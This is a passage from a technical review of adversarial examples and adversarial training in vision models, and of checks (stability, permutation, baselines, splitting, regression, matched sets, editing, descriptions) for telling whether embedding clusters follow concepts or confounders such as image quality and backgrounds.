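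To test whether non-robust features are independent artefacts, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on the images that look mislabelled and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If non-robust features were independent artefacts, the classifiers should do no better than guessing. When the new categories were assigned at random, the classifiers got 21–23% right on CIFAR-10 (guessing gives 10%) and 24–31% on nine ImageNet categories (guessing gives 11%).

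The fixed rule is again the fairer test, since any robust features learned in training would lower the score. With it, the classifiers got 11–14% right on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on the ImageNet categories. The ImageNet result is good evidence that some fragile features overlap with visible ones, but the CIFAR-10 result is barely better than guessing. An ordinary classifier scored between 47% and 80% on the same kinds of test image, so the other classifiers never learned most of what it can use there.

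Crawford and colleagues found indirect support for this overlap while studying why training on images rebuilt from robust features gives only limited protection. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on such images kept 42.2% accuracy against changes of up to 3 levels, but only 2.0% against changes of up to 8. An adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6%. At 8 levels, only 9.6% of the successful perturbations against the first network scored as bugs, so it had apparently learned fragile features again from images that were supposed to lack them. This makes sense if a robust feature such as a dog's face consists of many fragile parts, because a network can learn the parts from any picture of the face. Li and colleagues had instead taken weak results of this kind as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

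### Which claims are compatible

Most of these claims can be true together. Natural images contain fragile patterns that predict their category, and standard attacks often exploit them, but researchers can also find perturbations without such patterns. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict the fixed-rule result, as both sides agree. Springer and colleagues offer an account of where some of the patterns come from.

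Ilyas and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree largely about what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, while Li and colleagues call it useful only if networks can learn from it under several kinds of training. A pattern can easily meet the first standard but not the second. The dispute over rebuilt images is more substantial because it concerns a cause. Crawford and colleagues' explanation seems better there because they examined which perturbations worked, though it depends on their scoring method.

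### Do people perceive anything?

If fragile patterns are small parts of visible things, people might be slightly sensitive to them. Early experiments instead used fooling images, which are abstract patterns or static that a network confidently assigns to a category. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that close to 90% of participants agreed with the network about such images more often than chance.

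*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing. The average person matched the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half of the images.

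Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. The network labelled one image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared the visible feature (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For images that looked like static, agreement was at chance, and it was not significantly higher for any single image. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people to match to the network's label. It seems that people make educated guesses from colour and shape, while the networks respond to something else.

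These results provide little evidence about faint changes to photographs, which might make a cat look slightly more like a dog while leaving it recognizable as a cat. Dujmović and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people saw such photographs for about 70 milliseconds. The changes shifted participants' choices in the intended direction, but accuracy fell by less than 10%.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports a similar effect. People chose between two versions of a photograph, one of which a network scored as more typical of a target category. Neither choice contradicted what the photograph showed. Their choices leaned towards the higher-scoring version by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in two others, and the effect grew with the size of the perturbation. The smallest bias given in *Adversarial Examples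 Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the research, is 2 to 3%, at a perturbation size of 2.

The talk describes perturbations that work on several networks at once, which are the most likely to use real features rather than bugs. The bias in forced choices is therefore at least consistent with Springer and colleagues' view that some fragile patterns belong to visible things. But the bias is tiny compared with the effect on a network, and it appears only when researchers average many choices. Nobody would notice such a pattern while looking through a cluster. The effect on the brain is even less certain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a brain-scan study of areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, describes the effect of such targeted noise on brain responses as unknown.

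### Can people understand a network that uses such features?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Some interpretability researchers go further, arguing that if networks routinely learn features that predict well but mean nothing to people, then matching a network's parts to familiar concepts may never lead to a full understanding of it. A complete explanation might exist, but not in terms that people grasp intuitively. On this view, it would be better to put more effort into training networks that are robust and easier to interpret from the start.

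Nakkiran's bugs do little to weaken this argument, because finding them takes a special search, while the standard search finds features by default. The argument also applies directly to clusters. Someone who labels a cluster of 50 images "deer" is relying on intuition, and the label leaves out any faint pattern that helped group the images.

Springer and colleagues give the best reply, suggesting that non-robust features may be more interpretable than perturbations make them look. A perturbation shows the smallest change to an image that will alter a feature's response, and this may be very different from what normally causes the response. Suppose a unit responds to the fine texture of dogs' noses. The smallest change that activates it might be a meaningless-looking speckle spread over the whole picture. In ordinary photographs, though, the unit would respond to noses, and a person could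 discover this by studying those photographs closely.

This reply works for features that are parts of visible things, and there is reasonably good evidence that such features exist. It doesn't work for dataset artefacts, and given the low scores in the fixed-rule tests, many of the features could be artefacts. The pessimistic argument also depends on the premise that networks must rely on fragile patterns to perform well. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training, which reduces that reliance, lowered accuracy on normal images modestly, from 95.3% to 90.8%.

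## Does adversarial training make clusters more semantic?

Adversarial training should make clusters depend less on faint patterns and more on features people can see, and there is fairly good evidence that it does. But visible features include backgrounds, such as lawns and blue skies, as well as objects, such as animals and aircraft. Some adversarially trained networks rely on backgrounds more than ordinary networks do.

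### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets out adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is an image, y is its label, δ is any perturbation within a fixed limit, and E is the average over the training images. In practice, engineers approximate the inner maximum with a short search. Each round of training runs as follows.

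1. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in that direction, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times, for example ten.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

In the example with 10,000 pixels, the animal adds 3 to a cow photograph's score and the faint pattern adds 0.6. Suppose the network can multiply the pattern's contribution by a factor w of zero or more. An ordinary cow photograph scores 3 + 0.6w, so ordinary training favours a large w. But an attacker who changes every pixel by one level can subtract 6w, which leaves 3 − 5.4w. This worst-case score is highest when w is 0, so adversarial training should remove the pattern's contribution.

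This argument concerns the network's output. If small changes to an image can alter an embedding coordinate that the last layer ignores, altering that coordinate doesn't raise the loss. Adversarial training therefore doesn't penalize it, and it can still affect distances between images.

### Turning embeddings back into pictures

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proposed adversarial training as a way to get better embeddings as well as more secure networks. They found that the resulting embeddings are approximately invertible. If a program searches for an image with the same embedding as a given photograph, the result looks like the photograph, while the same search on an ordinary network tends to produce noise.

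Croce and colleagues repeated this with CLIP. They recovered the subject, colours and layout of the original photograph, and sometimes small lettering, from adversarially trained versions. They then used DINO to compare 100 photographs with their reconstructions. The average cosine similarity was 0.07 for ordinary CLIP, and 0.43 and 0.49 for two adversarially trained versions.

In these encoders, it is therefore much harder to make noise that has the same embedding as a dog photograph. Ordinary networks may still retain what a picture shows. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) attributes earlier failures to reconstruct images from a network's category scores to weak inversion methods, not to missing visual information. If colours and lettering can be recovered from an embedding, they can also affect its clusters. *Robustness Beyond Security*, a blog post on the same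 approach, argues that a good feature must be stable under small changes, but that this stability is not enough.

### Animals and vehicles

*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) examines how whole categories group together. Its first measure, a class-correlation matrix, comes from a stripped-down copy of the network.

1. Remove the activation functions and normalisation layers, and replace maximum pooling with averaging. The copy can now only multiply by fixed weights and add, so each category's score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant.
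2. Find the weights for each category by computing how much its score changes with each pixel value.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of categories.

In networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine was close to 1 between any two of the four vehicle categories and between any two of the six animal categories. It was close to −1 between a vehicle category and an animal category. This pattern was less clear in ordinary networks.

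The second measure uses the intact network. Bai and colleagues average the embeddings of each category to get its centre Z, then compute

F(a, b) = ‖Z_a − Z_b‖ / max over c of ‖Z_a − Z_c‖.

A value of 1 means b is the category farthest from a. In adversarially trained networks, animals again lay closer to animals and vehicles to vehicles. Bai and colleagues present both measures as coloured grids without an overall score, so it is hard to tell how much stronger the grouping is.

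The study concludes that adversarially trained networks extract more semantic features. But CIFAR-10's airplanes and ships often appear against sky or water, while its deer and frogs often appear against grass or earth. Colour and background could produce the same two groups, and the study does not control for either.

The correlation matrix gives a reason to suspect this. Cosines so close to 1 and −1 mean that every category's weights are nearly the same pattern or its reverse, so all ten scores in the stripped-down copy depend on almost the same weighted sum of pixel values. Such a sum can measure how blue the top of a picture is, but it can hardly recognise animals in different places and poses.

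Bai and colleagues also trained linear models, which only compute such sums. The adversarially trained one classified only 29.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary one, yet it still separated animals from vehicles. The grouping therefore doesn't require much ability to recognise animals or vehicles. The distances in the intact network are better evidence of semantic grouping, since that network can recognise objects, but background could influence them too.

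Another of their experiments bears on this indirectly. They trained a ResNet-18, both ordinarily and adversarially, on some of the categories in several broad groups, then tested whether it put images from unseen categories in the right group. When the groups were fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people, the adversarially trained network got 82.5% right and the ordinary one 80.75%. When all four groups were mammals, which differ less in colour and surroundings, the adversarially trained network got 28.0% right and the ordinary one 30.25% (guessing would give 25%). In four other selections of groups, the adversarially trained network did better by 0.2 to 5.4 points.

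We would expect this if the advantage came from colour and background. But each of the first two tests had only about 400 images, so the differences amount to seven and nine images and could easily be due to chance.

The grouping limits what an attacker can do. Against an adversarially trained network, perturbations of up to 8 levels changed the prediction from one animal to another fairly easily, but almost never from a vehicle to an animal.

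### Agreement with people

Croce and colleagues tested larger encoders. They took finished CLIP and DINO models and trained them further on ImageNet photographs, with perturbations of up to 4 levels. One version of this training uses the category labels. The other, called FARE, uses no labels and minimises

max over δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. It asks that even the worst perturbed image keep the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. Since this applies to the whole embedding, no fragile number can escape it.

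The main test was again whether an encoder agrees with people about which of two pictures is more similar to a reference. On unattacked images, adversarial training raised this agreement by 3 to 7 percentage points in all four CLIP models. This was surprising because such training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. DINO, which already agreed with people more often than the CLIP models, gained only 0.7 points. When Croce and colleagues trained the encoders directly on people's choices, ordinary and adversarially trained versions all reached about 94–96% agreement.

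The table compares three versions of one CLIP model on clean images. All figures are percentages, and the last row gives mean average precision.

| Test | Original | FARE | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More similar of two pictures | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| More similar of two patches, colours altered | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 50.7 | 51.2 | 48.1 |
| Naming ImageNet categories | 71.8 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
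| Naming categories in 13 other datasets | 71.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| Finding the same Paris landmark | 74.6 | 64.1 | 58.8 |

The pictures in the first test differ in ways such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, number of items and shape, so agreement with people on this test is mostly about how things look. The odd-one-out test comes closest to measuring whether an encoder groups objects as people do, because its three objects belong to different categories. On this test, FARE gained half a point and the version trained with labels lost 2.6 points.

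CLIP became clearly worse at naming categories after adversarial training. It names a category by comparing an image's embedding with caption embeddings, so part of the drop may come from the two no longer matching well. But landmark search also dropped by 10 to 16 points, even though it compares only images.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training emphasises robust features, which are probably more closely tied to high-level concepts. Their results support the narrower claim that distances between embeddings match people's sense of visual similarity better after this training. In separate tests on distorted patches, the gain from FARE was largest for altered colours, at about 10 points in every CLIP model. These gains are useful in a similarity measure, but they don't make clusters follow categories.

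### How many dimensions does "dog" have?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of why a faint change can move any photograph into any category. They define a category's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images, natural or not, that a network assigns to that category with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes 0.9.

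They estimate the number of dimensions of the set with the participation ratio,

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal component. If three directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them.

A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the first, which is twice as far on a line but only 1.07 times in ten dimensions. With limited samples this method underestimates the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound.

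A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. An ordinary network's region for one category had about 3,060 dimensions, measured by the participation ratio, while real photographs of one category had about 10. For CLIP, a region consisted of all images whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's embedding. These regions had more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, and the figure was about the same for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

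A region with nearly all 3,072 dimensions of the space is close to every image. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to a region of d dimensions includes the term (3,072 − d)/6. This term is about 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060.

Adversarially trained networks fit this account. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from those regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. In one network that kept 71% accuracy under attack, the regions for horse, dog and deer had 80 to 140 dimensions, and people could recognise some of the samples for these classes. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the regions had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, and the samples looked like noise.

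Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole region shrinks. Some of the shrinkage may come from their sampling method. If a region is close to every starting image, the search stops after a small change, and the samples keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise they started from. The number of dimensions and the distance from a random image are therefore partly the same measurement.

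The thresholds also exclude ordinary photographs. Robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60–70%, so a typical dog photograph lies outside the network's own "dog" region. Photographs of cats have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a matching CLIP caption, half the required value. The comparison with natural photographs leaves out drawings, cartoons and noisy pictures that people would also recognise as dogs.

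Even so, the results are good evidence that adversarially trained networks classify less of the space of noise images as dogs. We can't infer from them how ordinary photographs cluster, because those photographs make up almost none of these regions.

### Backgrounds can matter more

A change of 4 or 8 levels can't turn grass into sand, so there is no reason to expect adversarial training to remove the ground from an embedding. It is more likely to weaken faint traces, such as those left by JPEG compression. Blurring and other alterations during training already weaken these traces, but none of the studies above measured whether adversarial training does too.

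Adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows this mathematically for a linear model. Suppose a picture of a cow on grass has a value of 1 for the animal and 1 for the ground, and a network adds them with weights a and b. An attacker who can change these values by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 can lower the total by up to 0.5 × √(a² + b²).

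- With a = 1 and b = 0, the network uses only the animal, and the total falls from 1 to 0.5.
- With a = b = 0.5, the network also uses the ground, and the total falls from 1 to only about 0.65.

Using the ground makes the network safer, because the attacker has to spread the change over two features. This advantage disappears if the limit applies to each number separately, as a per-pixel limit does. The attacker can then lower the total by 0.5 × (|a| + |b|), which is 0.5 whether or not the network uses the ground. The advantage returns if the ground has a larger scale. If grass had a value of 3, a network could use the ground alone with a weight of 1/3, and the total would fall only to 0.83.

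Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation and half with a limit on the change to each pixel. In one test, they placed objects from ImageNet photographs on new backgrounds, either from the same category or from a random one. Nine of the ten networks with the Euclidean limit lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten with the per-pixel limit. One ResNet-50 with the Euclidean limit had a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

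A second test examines more directly what an embedding contains. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a new last layer to tell water birds from land birds, using pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. On pictures where the background did not match, all ten networks trained with the Euclidean limit, and six of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit, lost more accuracy than an ordinary network.

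A confounder can help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, depending on their category, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more closely the tint followed the category, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. Resistance to small perturbations is therefore not evidence that a network ignores confounders.

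Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that perturbations with a limit on how much each feature can change can instead make a classifier rely less on a confounder. This happened when the confounder was only moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation was strong but the intended feature separated the categories more easily than the confounder did. They used linear classifiers and artificial two-feature data, and they note that it is hard to measure how easily a feature separates categories in real images.

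Croce and colleagues adversarially trained their CLIP and DINO models with a limit on how much each pixel could change, and Moayeri and colleagues found that this type of limit had the weaker effect on background reliance. But none of the similarity tests placed the same object on different backgrounds, so it is unclear whether these encoders depend on the background more or less than the originals.

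## Which checks separate a concept from a confounder?

Eight checks can show whether a cluster follows a concept or a confounder that merely correlates with it. One is to place the same object on different backgrounds. Some checks need only the existing images, while others need new or altered ones. An example with a known answer shows how much the checks differ.

Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of dogs and 200 of cats. JPEG quality is low in 180 of the dog photographs but only 20 of the cat photographs. Encoder A groups the photographs purely by quality. Encoder B groups them by species but puts a random 10% of each species in the wrong cluster.

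A's low-quality cluster contains 180 dogs and 20 cats, and its other cluster contains 20 dogs and 180 cats. B's clusters have the same counts, so both encoders have a purity of 90%. Both clusterings also have 0.53 bits of mutual information with species, because knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about species from 1 bit to H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The table lists each check's results for the two encoders, roughly from the weakest check to the strongest. The description test comes last because, unlike the others, it measures whether people can understand what a cluster contains.

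| Check | A (quality) | B (species) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: images that two training runs group alike | 100% | 82% |
| Permutation: purity with true labels and with shuffled ones | 90%, 52% | 90%, 52% |
| Low-level baseline: images that a simple measure of JPEG quality groups in the same way | 100% | 82% |
| Splitting: information about species, given quality | 0 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Regression: weights of species and quality in the distances | 0 and 1 | 0.64 and 0 |
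| Matched set: purity when half of each species has low quality | 50% | 90% |
| Editing: high-quality cats that change cluster after saving at low quality | 100% | 0% |
| Description: members that people pick correctly from the word "dogs" | 90% | 90% |

### Repeated runs and shuffled labels

The simplest check is to train the network again from a different random start, or to cluster a different sample of images, and count how many images stay together. This rules out clusters that depend on a particular run or sample. In the example, though, the confounded encoder A scores higher on this check because it sorts by quality every time, while two runs of B make different random errors and agree on only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. Properties that are easy to compute may well produce the most stable clusters.

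A permutation test shuffles the species labels among the images many times and recomputes the purity each time. Shuffled labels give a purity of about 52% here, so 90% is not due to chance. But both encoders pass this test, because the link between quality and species is not due to chance either.

A stricter version shuffles the labels only among images of the same quality. A's purity then stays at exactly 90%, so the true labels do no better than shuffled ones and A fails. B's purity drops to about 76%, so its clusters must follow something about the species beyond image quality.

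Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, combined both checks across 162 vision models, using 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they broke down the similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions. Every picture has a value of zero or more on each dimension, and the pictures with the highest values form a loose group. The researchers then measured how well each dimension recurred in the other models. Because two lists of non-negative numbers always look somewhat alike, they corrected the scores by shuffling the order of the pictures.

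The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs of a single model typically reached 0.84. The ranking of the models changed little when the researchers used a random fifth of them (a rank correlation of 0.97). People looked at the top 64 pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, but only 4% of those that recurred most. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80% grouped pictures by a shared object or idea, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

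Recurrence across models is a useful sign of meaning, but it doesn't rule out confounders. Many of the models were trained on the same photographs, so a group based on blue water could recur in all of them. Recurrence is also weak evidence of importance, because dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as the widely shared ones did.

### Pixels, colour histograms and untrained networks

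Another check is to cluster the same images by raw pixels, an untrained network's embeddings or colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour. As with the handwritten digits, an encoder's high score is little evidence that it has learned the concept if these baselines score about as high.

It helps to compare the clusters image by image as well as by score. JPEG compression leaves small steps in brightness at the edges of its blocks, which a short program can measure. If the program measures quality perfectly, its clusters also have a purity of 90%, so neither encoder beats this baseline. But A's clusters are identical to the program's, while B's agree with them on only 82% of the images.

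A baseline covers only the properties it measures. JPEG quality barely changes a colour histogram, so both encoders could easily beat a histogram baseline.

Untrained networks are a broader baseline, and they can do better than you would expect from their plots. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares a small network before and after training on photographs of cats and automobiles. A t-SNE plot of the untrained network's embeddings showed no visible structure, but a point's nearest neighbour in the plot had the same label about 62% of the time, compared with 78% after training. If the two categories were equally common, guessing would give 50%, so training would account for only 16 of the trained network's 28 percentage points above chance. In Mahner and colleagues' study, by contrast, untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored close to the minimum.

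An untrained network's performance can also depend on technical choices. An earlier analysis used representational similarity analysis to compare networks with activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. An untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not when they were 32 pixels wide, as in training. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces this advantage to how the analysis normalised the brain responses. In a second dataset, from eight people, the untrained network never beat the trained one under the standard normalisation. A comparison with an untrained network, whether for clusters or for sparse autoencoder features, is more convincing if it holds under several reasonable choices.

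### Splitting the data by a suspected confounder

If we suspect JPEG quality, we can ask how much the clusters reveal about species among images of equal quality. This is the conditional mutual information,

I(C; S | Q) = Σ P(q) · I(C; S | Q = q),

where C is the cluster, S the species and Q the quality, and the sum runs over the quality levels q.

The 200 low-quality photographs show 180 dogs and 20 cats. B puts 162 of the dogs and 2 of the cats in its dog cluster, and the other 36 animals in its cat cluster. The uncertainty about the cluster is therefore H(0.18) ≈ 0.68 bits. Knowing the species reduces this to 0.47 bits, which is due to B's random errors. The difference is 0.21 bits, and the high-quality photographs give the same result. A puts all 200 low-quality photographs in a single cluster, so knowing the cluster gives no further information about the species, and A's conditional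 information is 0.

Among images of equal quality, the uncertainty about species is only 0.47 bits, so no encoder could score higher than that. B's score drops from 0.53 to 0.21 bits among these images, which is 45% of the maximum, compared with 53% in the whole collection. The drop in bits therefore doesn't mean that B relied on quality.

The split depends on the unusual images, here the 20 high-quality dogs and the 20 low-quality cats. Researchers sometimes plan for this when they collect data. De Jong and colleagues chose cancer types and medical centres so that most types came from several centres. Their collection covered 20 of the 25 possible combinations, with ten slides from each.

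In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) made a similar comparison for each image. Their main test used 20,400 small patches of lymph-node tissue.

1. For each patch, find the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis (tumour or normal) from other hospitals.
2. Find the five nearest patches with the opposite diagnosis from the same hospital.
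3. Compare the average distances to the two groups. The resulting margin lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the patches with the same diagnosis are closer.

k-NN classification identified tumours with 93–99% accuracy for all 20 pathology encoders. But the share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Four encoders with nearly the same accuracy, about 97%, had typical margins ranging from −0.44 to 0.20. DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher typical margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse at identifying tumours.

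High k-NN accuracy can't show whether an encoder groups patches by diagnosis or by hospital, because most of a patch's nearest neighbours share both. The first neighbour that shared only one was typically about the 149th. PathoROB's robustness index counts neighbours that share only one, but it looks for them within a small, fixed neighbourhood, so it left out more than half of these patches for every encoder.

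### Regression on several distance tables

Splitting becomes impractical with many suspected confounders, because each combination soon contains only a few images. Regression can handle several at once, including gradual ones such as brightness. The 400 photographs form 79,800 pairs. For each pair, one table gives the distance between the embeddings, another whether the species differ, and a third whether the qualities differ. The regression then looks for the weights that best fit

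distance = a + b × (species differ) + c × (qualities differ).

If the distance is 1 between images in different clusters and 0 otherwise, the species table alone has a correlation of 0.64 with either encoder's distances. When the regression includes both tables, encoder A's weights are 0 for species and 1 for quality, while encoder B's are 0.64 for species and 0 for quality.

The usual margins of error are far too narrow here because each photograph appears in 399 pairs. Shuffling whole images and repeating the regression works better. Errors in recording the confounder can do more harm. If the recorded quality is wrong for a random 10% of the photographs, A's weight for species rises from 0 to 0.45, even though A still ignores species. Splitting has the same weakness. An encoder can therefore seem to have learned a concept because someone measured the confounder badly.

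### When the confounder and the category coincide

If all 200 dog images had low quality and all 200 cat images had high quality, encoder A and an error-free version of B would group the images identically. Any statistic calculated from the clusters, species and quality records would be the same for both encoders, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

None of the checks on existing data can separate species from quality. Splitting by quality leaves only dogs in one half and only cats in the other, so the conditional information is 0 for both encoders. In the regression, the species and quality tables are identical, so a weight of 1 on species and 0 on quality fits as well as the reverse. More photographs from the same source would not help.

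If image quality varied somewhat among the dog images, we could check whether their embeddings vary with it. This could show that the encoder responds to quality, but not that quality causes the gap between dogs and cats. Testing that requires low-quality images of cats or high-quality images of dogs, which someone has to take or create.

A near-perfect match is almost as difficult as a perfect one. If quality matches species for 98% of the images, knowing an image's quality leaves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about its species, and the result depends on the remaining 2% of images.

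### Matched image sets

A matched set makes the confounder equally common in every category. With 100 low-quality and 100 high-quality photographs of each species, A's purity falls to 50%, while B's stays at 90%. PairCams and the slides scanned on five scanners also match the content. The pos-same and neg-same tests instead link the confounder to the category on purpose.

Delzer and Bender show how large the drop in accuracy can be in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). They trained classifiers on 800 images in which a confounder matched the label 98% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 200 images with the same bias and on a larger, balanced set, where guessing would give 50%.

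| Task | Confounder | Biased images | Balanced images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 97.5 | 51.1 |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 |
| Tissue slides | Colour cast | 99.0 | 55.3 |

The same reasoning applies to clusters as to classifiers. But matching equalises only the properties that someone chose to match. If the high-quality dog pictures are mostly studio portraits, a set balanced for quality may contain a new confounder.

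### Editing one property

Editing tests the cause claim most directly. In the example, we can save the 180 high-quality cats at low quality and compute their embeddings again. A moves all of them into the cluster with most of the dogs. B moves none, provided that its errors don't depend on quality. This works even when quality and species coincide completely, because the edit creates the missing combination. (It works in only one direction, since saving a picture at high quality does not restore detail that compression has removed.)

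Kauffmann and colleagues used this approach when they added logos to pictures of trucks. Lowe and colleagues did something similar with backgrounds in images from nine broad ImageNet categories and measured the effect on clusters. They removed the object by blacking it out or by covering the box around it with background texture. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same category or a random one. The table gives AMI scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over six clustering procedures. VICReg is another self-supervised method.

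| Encoder | Original | Object black | Object covered | New background, same category | New background, random category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 69 | 47 | 26 | 71 | 60 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 | 70 | 35 | 17 | 60 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 70 | 32 | 22 | 59 | 43 |
| ResNet-50, VICReg | 69 | 30 | 19 | 58 | 40 |
| ViT-B, DINO | 72 | 43 | 25 | 73 | 61 |

VICReg's score falls by 29 points with random backgrounds, but it falls by 11 even when the new background comes from the right category. Those 11 points probably come from the cutting and pasting, or from objects that don't quite fit their new surroundings. The remaining 18 points are a better estimate of the effect of a misleading background. The same estimate for the network trained with labels is 11 points.

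The columns without objects show a second artefact. Scores are much higher when the object is blacked out than when it is covered, presumably because a bird-shaped black patch still looks like a bird. Testing only with black patches would therefore have overestimated how much the background reveals.

Image generators can edit almost anything in a photograph, but they may also make unintended changes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editing method that made faces look older but also put dark patches on some women's chins. The paper attributes the patches to the link between age and beards in the pictures of men. If an encoder then placed these women's edited images in a different cluster, we wouldn't know whether it was responding to age or to the beard-like patches.

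*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check on image edits. Two programs find the object and mark the region that should change. The edit counts as valid only if the image changes enough inside this region and little outside it.

This check catches a misplaced beard but may miss a faint pattern, because it ignores differences below a threshold. An image generator may also alter the fine noise across the whole picture, and some encoders respond strongly to such changes. A sensible control is to make an irrelevant change with the same editor and measure how far the embedding moves. If it moves as far as it did for the edit of interest, that edit is weak evidence.

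Adversarial perturbations are also edits, but they are little use as a check because they work on untrained networks too.

### Describing a cluster and predicting its members

A name for a cluster is more convincing if it lets people predict which other images belong there. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tests whether people can make such predictions for clusters of ImageNet photographs from two self-supervised methods, SeLa and an earlier version of MoCo, with 3,000 clusters for each. Participants saw ten random images from a cluster, then chose which of two new images came from the same cluster. In another version, a written description replaced the ten examples.

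The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the least and most pure clusters they tested, where guessing would give 50%. (They measured purity with entropy, so these values are not shares of images.)

| Clusters | Purity | Examples, random outsider | Examples, outsider from the most similar cluster | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
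| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

People could easily learn many clusters that didn't match an ImageNet category. For example, SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, though ImageNet puts both in one category. But people were much less accurate when they had to tell a cluster's images from an image in the most similar cluster. A description such as "dog" may distinguish a cluster from trucks and flowers without explaining why it is separate from another cluster of dogs. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 clusters split the images too finely.

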